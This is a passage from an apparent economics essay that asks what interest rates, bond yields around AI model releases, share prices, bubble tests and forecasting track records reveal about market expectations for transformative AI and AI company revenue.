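Here *r* is the real interest rate, *g* is the growth rate of the economy, and *ρ* is how much people discount the future, from impatience or because they might not live to see it. The parameter *σ* measures how strongly people prefer steady spending to spending little at first and more later.

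If *ρ* is 1% and *σ* is 1, growth of 2% a year gives a real interest rate of 3%, and growth of 30% gives 31%. People who expect to be far richer in ten years have little reason to save today, so borrowers must offer them higher interest rates.

The risk of extinction also raises interest rates. Suppose people think there is a 50% chance that everyone will be dead in a year. Someone who borrows $10 at zero interest then expects to repay only $5 on average, so everyone wants to borrow until the interest rate reaches 100%. High rates could therefore reflect either optimism about AI or fear of extinction, while low rates are evidence that people expect neither outcome.

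Nobody knows when transformative AI will arrive, so Chow and colleagues also built a version with probabilities. Each year there is some chance that it arrives. If it does, there is a 15% chance that humanity dies out and an 85% chance that growth jumps to 30% a year. Without transformative AI, the model puts the 30-year real rate at 2.8%. Shorter timelines raise it:

| Chance of transformative AI | Rise in the 30-year real rate |
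|---|---|
| 10% by 2043 | 0.5 points |
| 20% by 2043 | 1.1 points |
| 45% by 2043 | about 3 points |
| 50% by 2032 | 6.5 points |
| 50% by 2027 | 13.0 points |

The actual US rate was 1.6% at the end of 2022 and still only about 2.5% in late 2025. An inflation-adjusted $100 due in 30 years is worth $62 today at 1.6% and $18 at 5.9%, the rate the model implies for a 45% chance of transformative AI by 2043. Holding such bonds was therefore an expensive mistake for anyone who expected transformative AI within ten years.

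The argument from real interest rates is much weaker against a small chance of transformative AI. The 30-year real rate rose by two percentage points during 2022, which Chow and colleagues attribute mostly to inflation, the war in Ukraine and central banks' response. A 10% chance of transformative AI by 2043 would add only about half a percentage point, so nobody could distinguish its effect from those of other causes.

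A chance that small, about 0.5% a year, can still account for most of a business's value. The hypothetical business that earns $10 million a year is worth $167 million if no break can happen, but about $630 million with a 0.5% yearly chance of a break that pays its owner $10 billion. Low interest rates are decent evidence that investors don't expect an explosion soon, but they are compatible with a small chance of the kind of huge payoff that makes AI companies so hard to value.

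### Savers who don't share in the growth

The equation represents everyone as one average person. If only a few people in Silicon Valley expect to become very rich, everyone else may go on saving, and rates may hardly move. Chow and colleagues reply that the rich few would matter most in the bond market because they hold so much of the wealth, and that growth of 30% a year would almost certainly benefit nearly everyone. I doubt the second reply, because total output could grow very fast while wages fell.

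Inequality could even push rates up. In Maresca's *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025), AI takes over human work, and each household's share of the AI workforce depends on how wealthy it is when that happens. Households therefore compete to own capital beforehand. Lenders give up some of that advantage, so they demand more interest, and one-year rates rise to between 10% and 16%, compared with about 3% without the competition. Actual rates are far lower, so either investors don't expect such competition soon or they haven't thought about it.

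Uncertainty about future income, by contrast, lowers interest rates. Suppose AI has an even chance of doubling a saver's income and of halving it. On average the saver will be 25% richer. But if *σ* is 1, an extra dollar will be worth half as much to the saver if their income doubles and twice as much if it halves. The average of 0.5 and 2 is 1.25, so the saver would pay up to $1.25 today for a guaranteed dollar later, leaving impatience aside. Faster expected growth would then come with a lower interest rate.

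Growth could also bring new kinds of goods instead of more of the old ones, as in a model by the economist Philip Trammell. A rich merchant in 1800 could not buy antibiotics at any price. If AI leads to such inventions, a dollar saved until they exist may be worth more than a dollar today. Relative prices raise a similar problem, because inflation-linked bonds follow the average price of a basket of goods. If AI made most of the basket nearly free while land stayed scarce, people would still have reason to save for a house.

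### Traders who can't wait

Chow and colleagues estimate that the possible mispricing of US government bonds alone is worth $1 trillion. If rates rose by three points, privately held bonds would lose about 12% of their $17 trillion value, with about half of that loss falling on bonds that mature in more than ten years. They argue that with so much money to be made, somebody should have corrected the price already.

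Several readers of the post thought investors couldn't make this money in practice. One pointed out that the trading firm Jane Street doesn't make bets on interest rates that could last for years, so an employee who believed in short timelines would have to leave and persuade someone else to put up hundreds of millions of dollars. The bet also pays only if other investors change their minds in time, so it would never pay if AI killed everyone overnight. Even a winner might have only three years of normal life left in which to spend the money.

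Borrowing avoids part of this problem, because someone who expects the world to end can spend the money now, whether or not other investors ever come to agree. But few people can borrow for 30 years at close to the government's rate.

The readers also argued over the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, a useful test of how investors handle an unfamiliar danger. One had been discussing emergency supplies with housemates on 6 February 2020, two weeks before American share prices began to crash. Another found that 21 February was the first day on which at least three countries outside China each reported ten or more new cases. Investors seem to have waited until the virus was visibly spreading, even though the argument for worrying was public weeks earlier. If they treat AI the same way, low interest rates show that growth hasn't sped up yet, but are weak evidence of whether it will.

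### Bond yields around model releases

A bond's yield is the yearly return to someone who buys it today and keeps it to the end, so the yield falls when the price rises. If investors think about transformative AI, yields should move when they learn something new about it. Andrews and Farboodi (2025) tested this in *Pricing Transformative AI* on 15 release events from 2023 and 2024, and found that long-term US yields fell by an average of more than 0.12 percentage points. The simple equation predicts that yields rise on good news about AI.

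Their latest version, *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (July 2026), covers 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released models. It tracks yields for 15 or 30 trading days before and after each release. Average yields again fell, by more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. The fall typically began 10 to 15 trading days before the release, perhaps because some outsiders had already tried the models.

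Many other things move bond yields, so Andrews and Farboodi compared the real release dates with 5,000 sets of random dates. In the 15-day window, random dates produced a change this extreme about 4% of the time, after allowing for the number of bonds tested. In the 30-day window, they did so 13% of the time, so the evidence from that window is weak.

The pattern is clearer when the releases are split into good and bad news about the pace of AI. For 17 of them, forecasters on the website Metaculus moved their median date for general AI closer, and yields fell. For the other 13, the date moved further away, and yields barely changed. The 30-day result for the first group would occur by chance about 4% of the time. Dropping any single release, including the pair that came out four days after Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023, leaves the estimates much the same.

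The fall in yields is harder to explain. A simple model with one average investor can explain it if each release lowered expected annual growth by about 0.05 percentage points, or lowered the yearly chance of extinction or an end to scarcity by about 0.1 points. Over all 30 releases, the first explanation adds up to a fall of about 1.5 points in expected growth. Chow and colleagues assumed growth of only 1.8% a year without transformative AI, so investors would have to believe that three years of better chatbots had removed most of the growth they expected. I don't think that can be right, and Andrews and Farboodi don't insist on it.

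They discuss three other explanations. The first is a 2026 model in which Maresca reaches nearly the reverse of his earlier result. In it, AI makes the owners of risky assets richer while people who buy safe bonds lose income. The bond buyers then save more, so yields fall even though the economy grows faster. In the second, a model by the economist Ricardo Caballero, the gains go to wealthy households, which save much of what they receive. The third is that AI-driven growth would raise tax revenue and make US government debt safer. But the price of insurance against a US default showed no strong pattern around the releases, which counts against this explanation.

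*Does AI Raise or Lower Neutral Rates*, from the large bond investor PIMCO, suggests that AI could hold interest rates down for some years by encouraging cautious saving and improving public finances, even if it eventually raises growth.

Marginal Revolution's *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025) answered its title question "No", whereas Andrews and Farboodi conclude that investors do take the possibility seriously. The two answers are less opposed than they sound, because something about these releases seems to matter to government bond buyers, but yields show no sign of a coming explosion of growth shared by everyone.

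Björkegren's *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) found that long-term yields fell around the release of closed models but rose around the release of open ones, which anyone can download and run. This makes me less confident in any single explanation. Open models may spread the gains more widely, which would fit the explanations based on inequality. The opposite movements also mean that AI progress as a whole could have a smaller effect on yields than the closed releases suggest.

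The direct effect on an AI company's valuation is small. Cutting the discount rate by 0.1 percentage points raises the value of the $10 million business by less than 2%. Andrews and Farboodi also checked share prices and found that neither the S&P 500 nor Nvidia moved in a consistent way around the releases.

### AI shares as insurance

*Hedging the Singularity* models the high price of AI shares as partly an insurance premium, not only a forecast of high profits.

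The insured event is a "singularity", a sudden jump in AI productivity that raises total consumption by 50% but halves the typical investor's share of it. This leaves the investor with 0.5 × 1.5 = 75% of their previous consumption, while dividends from AI shares more than triple. Founders and early backers hold the private companies that gain most, so listed AI shares are the best protection available to the typical investor.

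With the model's assumption about risk, an extra dollar is worth about 3.2 times as much to an investor who has lost a quarter of their consumption. AI shares pay out most in exactly those circumstances, so investors accept a high price for them:

| Yearly chance of a singularity | AI shares: price in years of dividends | Other shares |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10.4 | 9.8 |
| 0.5% | 15.5 | 11.1 |
| 1.0% | 26.5 | 13.3 |

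These figures leave out the risk of extinction. If a fifth of singularities killed everyone, the price of AI shares in the last row would fall to 20.5 years of dividends, because the shares can't insure investors against a singularity that kills them.

If a singularity left investors' own consumption unchanged, AI shares would have no value as insurance. Solving the model's equations again for this case, with the dividends and odds in the last row, gives a price of about 12 years of dividends for AI shares and 10 for other shares. More than half of the AI shares' price of 26.5 therefore comes from fear of being displaced. An analyst who took the whole price as a forecast of dividends would badly overestimate what investors expect.

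The parameters are illustrative, and the paper's evidence that AI shares carry such a premium is thin. It notes that the technology-heavy Nasdaq index has risen about 50% more than the S&P 500 since 2015, but rising profits explain part of that. If investors did buy AI shares as insurance, one might also expect Nvidia's share price to rise when a new model brought job displacement closer, but Andrews and Farboodi found no such pattern. Still, the mechanism is plausible. A programmer who fears losing their job to AI has a good reason to own shares in the company that might replace them, even at a price that looks too high to people without that fear.

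### Beliefs that produce the same price

A share price, like OpenAI's $852 billion valuation, can fit very different beliefs even when nobody is buying insurance. Suppose a share costs $100. One investor thinks the company is a useful, steady business worth $100 a share. Another thinks the business is worth $50 a share but sees a 2% chance that it will build something that makes each share worth $2,550. She also values the share at $100 (0.98 × $50 + 0.02 × $2,550).

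Options could in principle distinguish between the two investors' views. The right to buy the share for $500 at some future date is worth nothing to the first investor and about $41 to the second, before discounting. But options on shares seldom run for more than about three years, and many of the payoffs people hope for from AI are further off than that.

The two investors also react differently to bad news. If the second one decides that the chance is 1% instead of 2%, her estimate drops by a quarter, to $75, even though the company has lost no customers and its accounts haven't changed.

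On 27 January 2025, Nvidia's shares fell by about 17% and the company lost nearly $600 billion of market value, at the time the largest one-day loss of any company. Investors were reacting to the success of DeepSeek, which said it had trained its models cheaply and whose R1 model rivalled leading American ones. If good models needed fewer chips, Nvidia's prospects were worse. The shares did not fall until a week after DeepSeek released R1, and the model R1 was built on had been out since December.

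A basket of US software shares fell by about 6% on 3 February 2026, after Anthropic released add-ons that let Claude take on legal, sales and other office work. The Nasdaq fell on 5 November, shortly before Anthropic's listing.

These falls look like verdicts on AI, but a very small change of mind could produce them. Suppose that investors in the $10 million business had ruled out a break that would leave it worthless. The last column shows the yearly chance of a break they would have to start believing in to mark it down by the same percentage:

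| Date | What fell | Size of fall | Yearly chance of a break |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 January 2025 | Nvidia | 17% | 1.2% |
| 3 February 2026 | US software shares | 6% | 0.4% |
| 5 November 2026 | Nasdaq index | nearly 6% | 0.4% |

Nobody can measure the chance of a break to within half a percentage point, so falls like these will keep happening however smoothly AI improves. An investor who might have to sell within a year should worry about them even if every forecast of AI capability is accurate.

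The fear behind the DeepSeek fall has not come true so far. Nvidia's revenue was about $39 billion in the quarter that ended in January 2025. It was $81.6 billion in the first quarter of its 2027 financial year, which ended in spring 2026 (Wang and Chen, *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?*, 2026). Cheaper AI seems to have led customers to buy more computing, which is the response Nordhaus's demand test is meant to detect.

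### Testing for a bubble

Economists define a bubble as the part of a price that expected future cash can't justify. People pay it only because they expect to sell for more later. To give buyers a normal return, the bubble has to grow at the discount rate for as long as it lasts. It therefore makes up a growing share of the price, and the price rises faster and faster.

The usual statistical test looks for that acceleration:

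change in price = *α* + *β* × previous price + noise

Economists usually run this regression on the logarithm of the price and add recent changes as a control. If *β* is zero, today's price doesn't help predict tomorrow's change. If *β* is clearly above zero, the price rises faster the higher it gets, which economists call explosive.

Sarkar and Wells (2026), in *Is There an AI Bubble?*, adapted this test for shares whose volatility changes a lot, because a burst of volatility can look like explosive price growth. They still found widespread exuberance among AI-related companies. The signs were especially strong for Alphabet and the chipmaker TSMC in the current cycle, and Nvidia had an explosive episode from January to August 2024.

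Nvidia's case also shows the limits of the test. Sarkar and Wells date the end of the bubble to August 2024, but in their data the shares were higher by November, at $147, up from about $18 in January 2023. An explosive rise in a share price may be a reasonable response to rapidly growing profits.

In *Technology Fundamentals and False Bubble Detection*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) simulated a share market with no bubble, in which a new technology raises dividend growth for a while and then matures. A widely used version of the test for bubbles should have falsely detected one in 5% of the simulations. It did so in 93% of them when applied to prices, and in all of them when applied to prices divided by dividends.

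They solve this by using productivity, IT investment and patents to estimate the part of the price that technology can explain, then testing only the remainder for explosive growth. For the dot-com boom, the adjusted test still detects explosive growth from December 1999 to March 2000, when the Nasdaq peaked. For the AI rally from 2020 to 2025, it detects none in the index, though Tesla and Apple individually show some signs of it.

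That is mildly reassuring, but the adjustment has an obvious weakness, which Chen and colleagues acknowledge, because a bubble can itself raise investment. If companies buy chips because their share prices are high, the test counts the chips as a sound reason for those prices. Heavy spending on data centres is also what worries many people about the AI boom. Since this bias could hide a bubble, the test's detection of one in the dot-com era is stronger evidence than its failure to detect one in AI.

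Wang and Chen propose combining several methods, including cash-flow valuations, tests for explosive prices, measures of hype, and checks on whether investment pays for itself. They explain how to do this but present no new estimates, so their conclusions rest on judgement. They call AI a real technological revolution with "localized bubble dynamics". They see the most risk in speculative data centres, thinly profitable AI applications and private companies that build AI models, and much less in profitable chip sellers.

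A technology can succeed while many of its early investors get poor returns. In the railway boom of the 1840s, investors borrowed heavily, built too many lines and speculated in land. The railways were useful for generations, but many of the people who paid for them lost money. The internet changed the economy about as much as its promoters had hoped, but most dot-com shares were still far too expensive. The railway boom is the closer match for data centres, because railway companies still had to pay interest on their debts when their lines were half empty.

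There is also an important difference. Railway track lasted for decades, so a line that was built too early could wait for its passengers, while an AI chip may be outdated in a few years. Wang and Chen's payback condition shows how much that matters:

yearly revenue needed = investment / useful life + running costs + cost of capital × investment

Goldman Sachs estimates that AI-related investment will total $765 billion in 2026. If everything it buys lasts five years and investors want a 10% return, that one year's spending has to bring in about $230 billion a year on top of the cost of electricity and staff. If it lasts three years, the figure is about $330 billion. Damodaran puts the whole market for AI products at about $250 billion a year. The real gap between required revenue and AI product sales is smaller, because some of the investment goes into buildings that will outlast several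 generations of chips, and some of the chips improve advertising and search rather than run products sold separately. But Goldman expects yearly investment to double to about $1.6 trillion by 2031, and revenue would have to grow considerably faster than that to close the gap.

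## How well forecasts of AI progress and AI revenue have done

Goldman's investment figure for 2031 and the future revenues in any valuation of Anthropic or OpenAI are forecasts. Enough earlier AI forecasts have reached their target dates to check how far ahead such figures can be trusted.

The largest set of forecasts comes from a survey by the website AI Digest. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) reports that 421 people took part between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their median answers with the results. Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, took the same survey and published new forecasts in January 2026. Nine forecasters answered the survey's revenue question again in February 2025, in Metaculus' *What will be the sum of OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI's publicly reported* (2025). The AI Futures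 Project published the *AI 2027* scenario, which contained many figures, in April 2025 and graded them in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026). Ryan Greenblatt revised his expectations in August 2025, in Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025).

In the table, revenue means the run rate (recent revenue scaled up to a full year), and the error is how far the outcome was above or below the forecast.

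| Forecaster | Date | Quantity | Forecast | Outcome | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Digest survey | Winter 2024–25 | RE-Bench (AI research tasks), end of 2025 | 1.1 | 1.13 | +3% |
| AI Digest survey | Winter 2024–25 | SWE-bench Verified (fixing software), end of 2025 | 88% | 80.9% | −8% |
| AI Digest survey | Winter 2024–25 | Cybench (computer security), end of 2025 | 62% | 82% | +32% |
| AI Digest survey | Winter 2024–25 | OSWorld (everyday computer use), end of 2025 | 60% | 72.6% | +21% |
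| AI Digest survey | Winter 2024–25 | FrontierMath (hard mathematics), end of 2025 | 40% | 40.7% | +2% |
| AI Digest survey | Winter 2024–25 | Revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, end of 2025 | $16bn | $30.4bn | +90% |
| Metaculus | February 2025 | The same revenue | $18.2bn | $30.4bn | +67% |
| *AI 2027* | April 2025 | SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% | −12% |
| *AI 2027* | April 2025 | OpenAI's revenue, end of 2025 | $18bn | about $20bn | +11% |
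| *AI 2027* | April 2025 | Leading company's revenue, 2026 | $55bn | $81bn by October | +47% |
| Greenblatt, Redwood Research | August 2025 | Doubling time of METR's horizons over two years | 170 days | about 110 days so far | −35% |
| Ajeya Cotra | January 2026 | Longest METR horizon, end of 2026 | 24 hours | 27 hours by November | +13% |
| Cotra | March 2026 | The same horizon | over 100 hours | 27 hours by November | at least −73% |
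| Ajeya Cotra | January 2026 | Revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, end of 2026 | $110bn | about $151bn by November, without xAI | +37% |

### Overreacting to the latest model

The AI Digest respondents forecast benchmark results well. Many also gave a range that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the result, and across the five tests an average of 81% of those ranges contained it.

Some forecasters had an advantage, however, because OpenAI announced its reasoning model o3 while the survey was open. The best FrontierMath score rose from 2% to about 24%, so people who answered in January already knew about an increase that people who answered in early December had to predict. The median forecast for that test was around 30% too low before the announcement and around 10% too low afterwards.

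Greenblatt had seen reasonable arguments for very fast progress in 2025, which might have meant a time horizon of eight hours by August. The longest horizon METR had reported was still only 4 hours 49 minutes in January 2026. Greenblatt roughly halved his probability that AI would take over all AI research within three years, and predicted that horizons would double about every 170 days for the next two years. METR's latest estimate of the doubling time is about 110 days, which is much closer to the 96 days he had said would be needed for a milestone he thought unlikely than to his forecast.

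An error of this size changes estimates of how long a product will keep its customers. If they leave once time horizons have doubled three times, the product lasts 17 months under Greenblatt's forecast and 11 months under METR's estimate.

The slowdown that *METR Time Horizons* forecast for 2026 or 2027 hasn't happened yet either, but the forecast period has a year left.

Cotra erred in the other direction when she revised her forecast. In January she forecast 24 hours, with a range of 15 to about 40 hours from her 20th to her 80th percentile. Within weeks METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, and in March Cotra called her forecast much too conservative and guessed that the figure would pass 100 hours by the end of the year. METR's estimate of 27 hours is close to her January forecast. The comparison is rough because METR has since moved to harder tasks, and the year isn't quite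 over.

These forecasters all seem to have put too much weight on the most recent model. Greenblatt became too pessimistic after GPT-5, Cotra too optimistic after Opus 4.6, and the FrontierMath forecasters slightly too optimistic after o3. These are only three cases, but an investor who revises a valuation after every model release could make the same mistake.

*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) describes a survey that ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. The longest METR time horizon at 80% success was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and the median expert predicted 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, METR published a result of 3 hours 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos, so most of the predicted rise had happened before the survey closed.

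The experts' longer forecast looks worse. They gave even odds that a model would reach eight hours at 80% success by 2030. Going from 3.1 hours to eight would take about five months at METR's latest doubling time, and less than ten months at the old seven-month pace. The superforecasters, who have a proven record of unusually accurate predictions, gave a median of 2028.

### Why revenue was harder to predict

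The AI Digest respondents underestimated revenue by nearly half, even though they were unusually excited about AI. Half of them expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Only 58% of the ranges they gave with 80% confidence contained the true revenue, which also fell outside the middle half of the Metaculus forecast ($13.8 billion to $26.2 billion).

About half of the error came from old data. The survey gave the companies' current revenue as $4.7 billion, a figure that used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. By December the true total was about $6.4 billion:

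forecast: $4.7 billion × 3.4 = $16 billion

outcome: $6.4 billion × 4.75 = $30.4 billion

With the right starting figure, the same growth rate would have given a forecast of nearly $22 billion, and the outcome would have been 40% above the forecast instead of 90%. An investor who can read a company's quarterly accounts should therefore do better than the survey, but would still have underestimated how much growth sped up.

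Revenue again grew faster than expected in 2026. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) reports that the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic rose from $30 billion to $105 billion by August. Anthropic's filing shows that it alone had reached about $81 billion by 31 October (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026*, 2026), and *AI: Anthropic vs OpenAI, the Frontier Scoreboard* (Parekh, 2026) puts OpenAI at about $70 billion in late November. Together that is about $151 billion, above Cotra's median forecast of $110 billion but well inside her range of $60 billion to $300 billion.

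Cotra also described her forecast of $110 billion as roughly a fivefold increase on $30.5 billion, but it is only a 3.6-fold increase. Fivefold growth would have given about $152 billion, almost exactly where the two companies stood in November.

Not every revenue forecast was too low. In 2024 the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner sketched a path to a run rate of about $100 billion, and *Situational awareness a two year scorecard* judged AI revenue to be meaningfully behind it. The combined run rate of OpenAI and Anthropic had passed $100 billion by August 2026, but neither company had passed it alone.

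Companies know their own orders and prices, which helps them forecast revenue a few months ahead, but their projections for two years ahead can be as wrong as an outsider's. OpenAI's projections, which leaked during 2025, put that year's revenue at about $13 billion, and its audited accounts show $13.07 billion. A projection for the year in progress is partly a count of sales already made. Anthropic's leaked projection for 2027 was about $35 billion, but the company booked more than $33 billion in the first nine months of 2026, so it will pass that projection a year early.

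Small errors in predicting test scores can become large errors in predicting revenue, which helps explain why people could predict the scores but not the revenue. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), from the AI Futures Project, finds that the leading AI company's revenue has grown about tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. If that continues, forecasting 165 points when the result is 170 would make the revenue forecast too low by a factor of 10^(5/15), or about 2.2. The relationship rests on a few years of data and leaves out prices and the supply of chips, so revenue may track the index less closely than this.

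Even a good revenue forecast may not predict a share price. *AI 2027* valued the leading company at $2.5 trillion in 2026 on revenue of $55 billion, or about 45 times revenue. Parekh gives Anthropic a market value of about $1.2 trillion on revenue of $81 billion, or about 15 times revenue. The scenario therefore overestimated the company's value by about a factor of two even though it underestimated revenue.

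The next forecast to fail could easily be too high. Ehsan (2026), in *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion*, notes a warning in the same filing that Anthropic's growth may slow sharply.

### What economists and AI experts expect for the whole economy

AI companies can only keep growing this fast for long if the rest of the economy finds ways to use what they sell. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked 69 economists, 52 people who work on AI in companies or policy organisations, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public about the American economy. The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026 and took respondents eight hours on average.

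Participants first gave their best forecasts, then new ones assuming slow, moderate or rapid AI progress up to 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI outperforms people at most mental and physical tasks, finishes years of research in months or days, and can replace any freelance programmer. On average the economists gave that scenario a 14% chance and the superforecasters 12.6%.

The table gives the medians. Growth is the yearly average over the five years ending in 2030 or 2050. Participation is the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one, which was 62.6% at the start of 2025.

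| | Growth to 2030 | If AI progress is rapid | Growth to 2050 | If AI progress is rapid | Participation in 2050 | If AI progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% | 58.3% | 55.0% |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% | 60.0% | 54.0% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% | 58.2% | 54.6% |
| Public | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% | 60.0% | 57.7% |

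The groups' forecasts of growth to 2030 barely differ. Each group's forecast rises by about one percentage point if it assumes rapid AI progress. The forecasts differ substantially only by 2050, when the AI experts' median is 1.8 points above the economists'. All the medians are far below the 30% annual growth that Chow and colleagues assumed for transformative AI.

The American economy would be 25% larger in 2050 under the economists' rapid scenario than under their ordinary forecast, because even one extra percentage point of annual growth adds up over time. The economists attribute roughly half of the fall in labour force participation in that scenario to AI, equivalent to around 10 million jobs, and most of the rest to an ageing population.

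These differences have a small effect on a valuation. With the discount rate still at 10%, the business earning $10 million a year is worth $133 million if its income grows with the economy at 2.5% a year, and $154 million if both grow at 3.5%. The gain would be smaller if interest rates rose too.

However, there is a lot of uncertainty around these medians. For growth around 2050 in the rapid scenario, the economists' typical 80% range runs from 1% to 7%. Disagreement is also greater within each group than between groups. Karger and colleagues trace most of the experts' disagreement about the long run to the economic effects of very capable AI, rather than to how soon it will arrive. Knowing future benchmark scores would therefore leave most of that disagreement unresolved for an investor.

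Nobody can grade these forecasts before 2030, but parts of the scenarios can already be checked. In the slow scenario, which the economists gave a 39% chance, AI can handle half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person a day. Public models already complete half of the METR tasks that take a person 27 hours, so that part may have arrived four years early. However, METR's tasks are better specified than most freelance work, and the scenario also requires AI to be as cheap and reliable as a person.

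The sample is also a reason for some caution. Only about 3% of the experts whom Karger and colleagues contacted completed the survey. The Forecasting Research Institute's summary, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), calls the participants leading economists, but only two of the 69 came from the group that the researchers had selected for being well known. Respondents were younger and more often European than the economists invited. Reweighting for experience and region changed the results little, but it can't correct for a greater interest in AI among people willing to spend eight hours on the subject.

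### Months, one year and several years

Extending a trend line has worked well for predicting AI capabilities about six months ahead, except when reasoning models arrived. Good forecasters looking a year ahead have come within about a third of most benchmark results, but they have underestimated revenue by up to a factor of two.

Forecasts of AI progress made three years ahead have a poor record. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* looks back at a 2022 tournament with 169 experts and superforecasters. AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%. Across that result and three other AI tests, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average chance of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%.

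The same forecasters were too optimistic about green energy, so they don't underestimate technology in general. They expected machines to remove at least 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. Individual forecasters also did no better than a formula that extended the current trend. This was partly because many of the questions concerned rare events or things that change slowly, so it doesn't prove that a trend line is the best guide to AI.

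Forecasts of more distant milestones are unstable. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that AI researchers' median date for machines that beat people at every task moved 13 years earlier, to 2047, between two rounds of a large survey a year apart. The same researchers put the full automation of all jobs in 2116. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, moved his median date for automated programming from late 2029 to mid-2028 within three months, according to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). His group's dates had moved later during 2025.

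The error in a ten-year revenue forecast depends on whether yearly errors cancel out. In 2025, growth was about 1.4 times what the AI Digest respondents expected. The same error every year would make a forecast too low by a factor of 2.7 after three years and about 29 after ten. If errors of that size are instead independent and as likely to be high as low, the typical error after ten years is a factor of about 2.9, because 1.4 is raised to the power √10 instead of 10. Most of the revenue errors of 2025 and 2026 were underestimates, but growth probably won't beat forecasts forever.

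Past accuracy doesn't help an investor choose whose long-term view to trust. In the 2022 tournament, participants' accuracy on short-term questions was almost uncorrelated with their views on the risks humanity faces this century. Among the AI Digest respondents, those who expected very powerful AI by 2030 forecast benchmark results about as accurately as those who expected it later.

Much of the record also comes from forecasters who grade their own predictions. The annual State of AI Report counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses among its 69 forecasts since 2018. Readers can't judge that 48% hit rate without stated probabilities, because it would be excellent for bold predictions but poor for safe ones.

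The grading of *AI 2027* depends heavily on choices like these. A grading early in 2026 put real progress at about 65% of the scenario's pace. Averaging over individual predictions instead of categories would have given 75%, because nearly half of the predictions concerned computing power. An August update raised the estimate to between 70% and 90%, but it left out some older predictions, including the SWE-bench one, which had come in low. At 75% of the scenario's pace, the leading company would prefer AI to its human programmers by mid-2027, compared with early 2028 at 60%.

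The table contains fewer independent tests than forecasts. The AI Digest respondents, Cotra and the Metaculus forecasters all missed the same growth at the same companies in the same year, so their three errors are close to one piece of evidence. Even ten years of independent yearly forecasts would be a limited test, because a forecaster whose 80% ranges contain the result 80% of the time would still have a 12% chance of getting six or fewer right. Large AI companies have been selling chatbots for only about four years.
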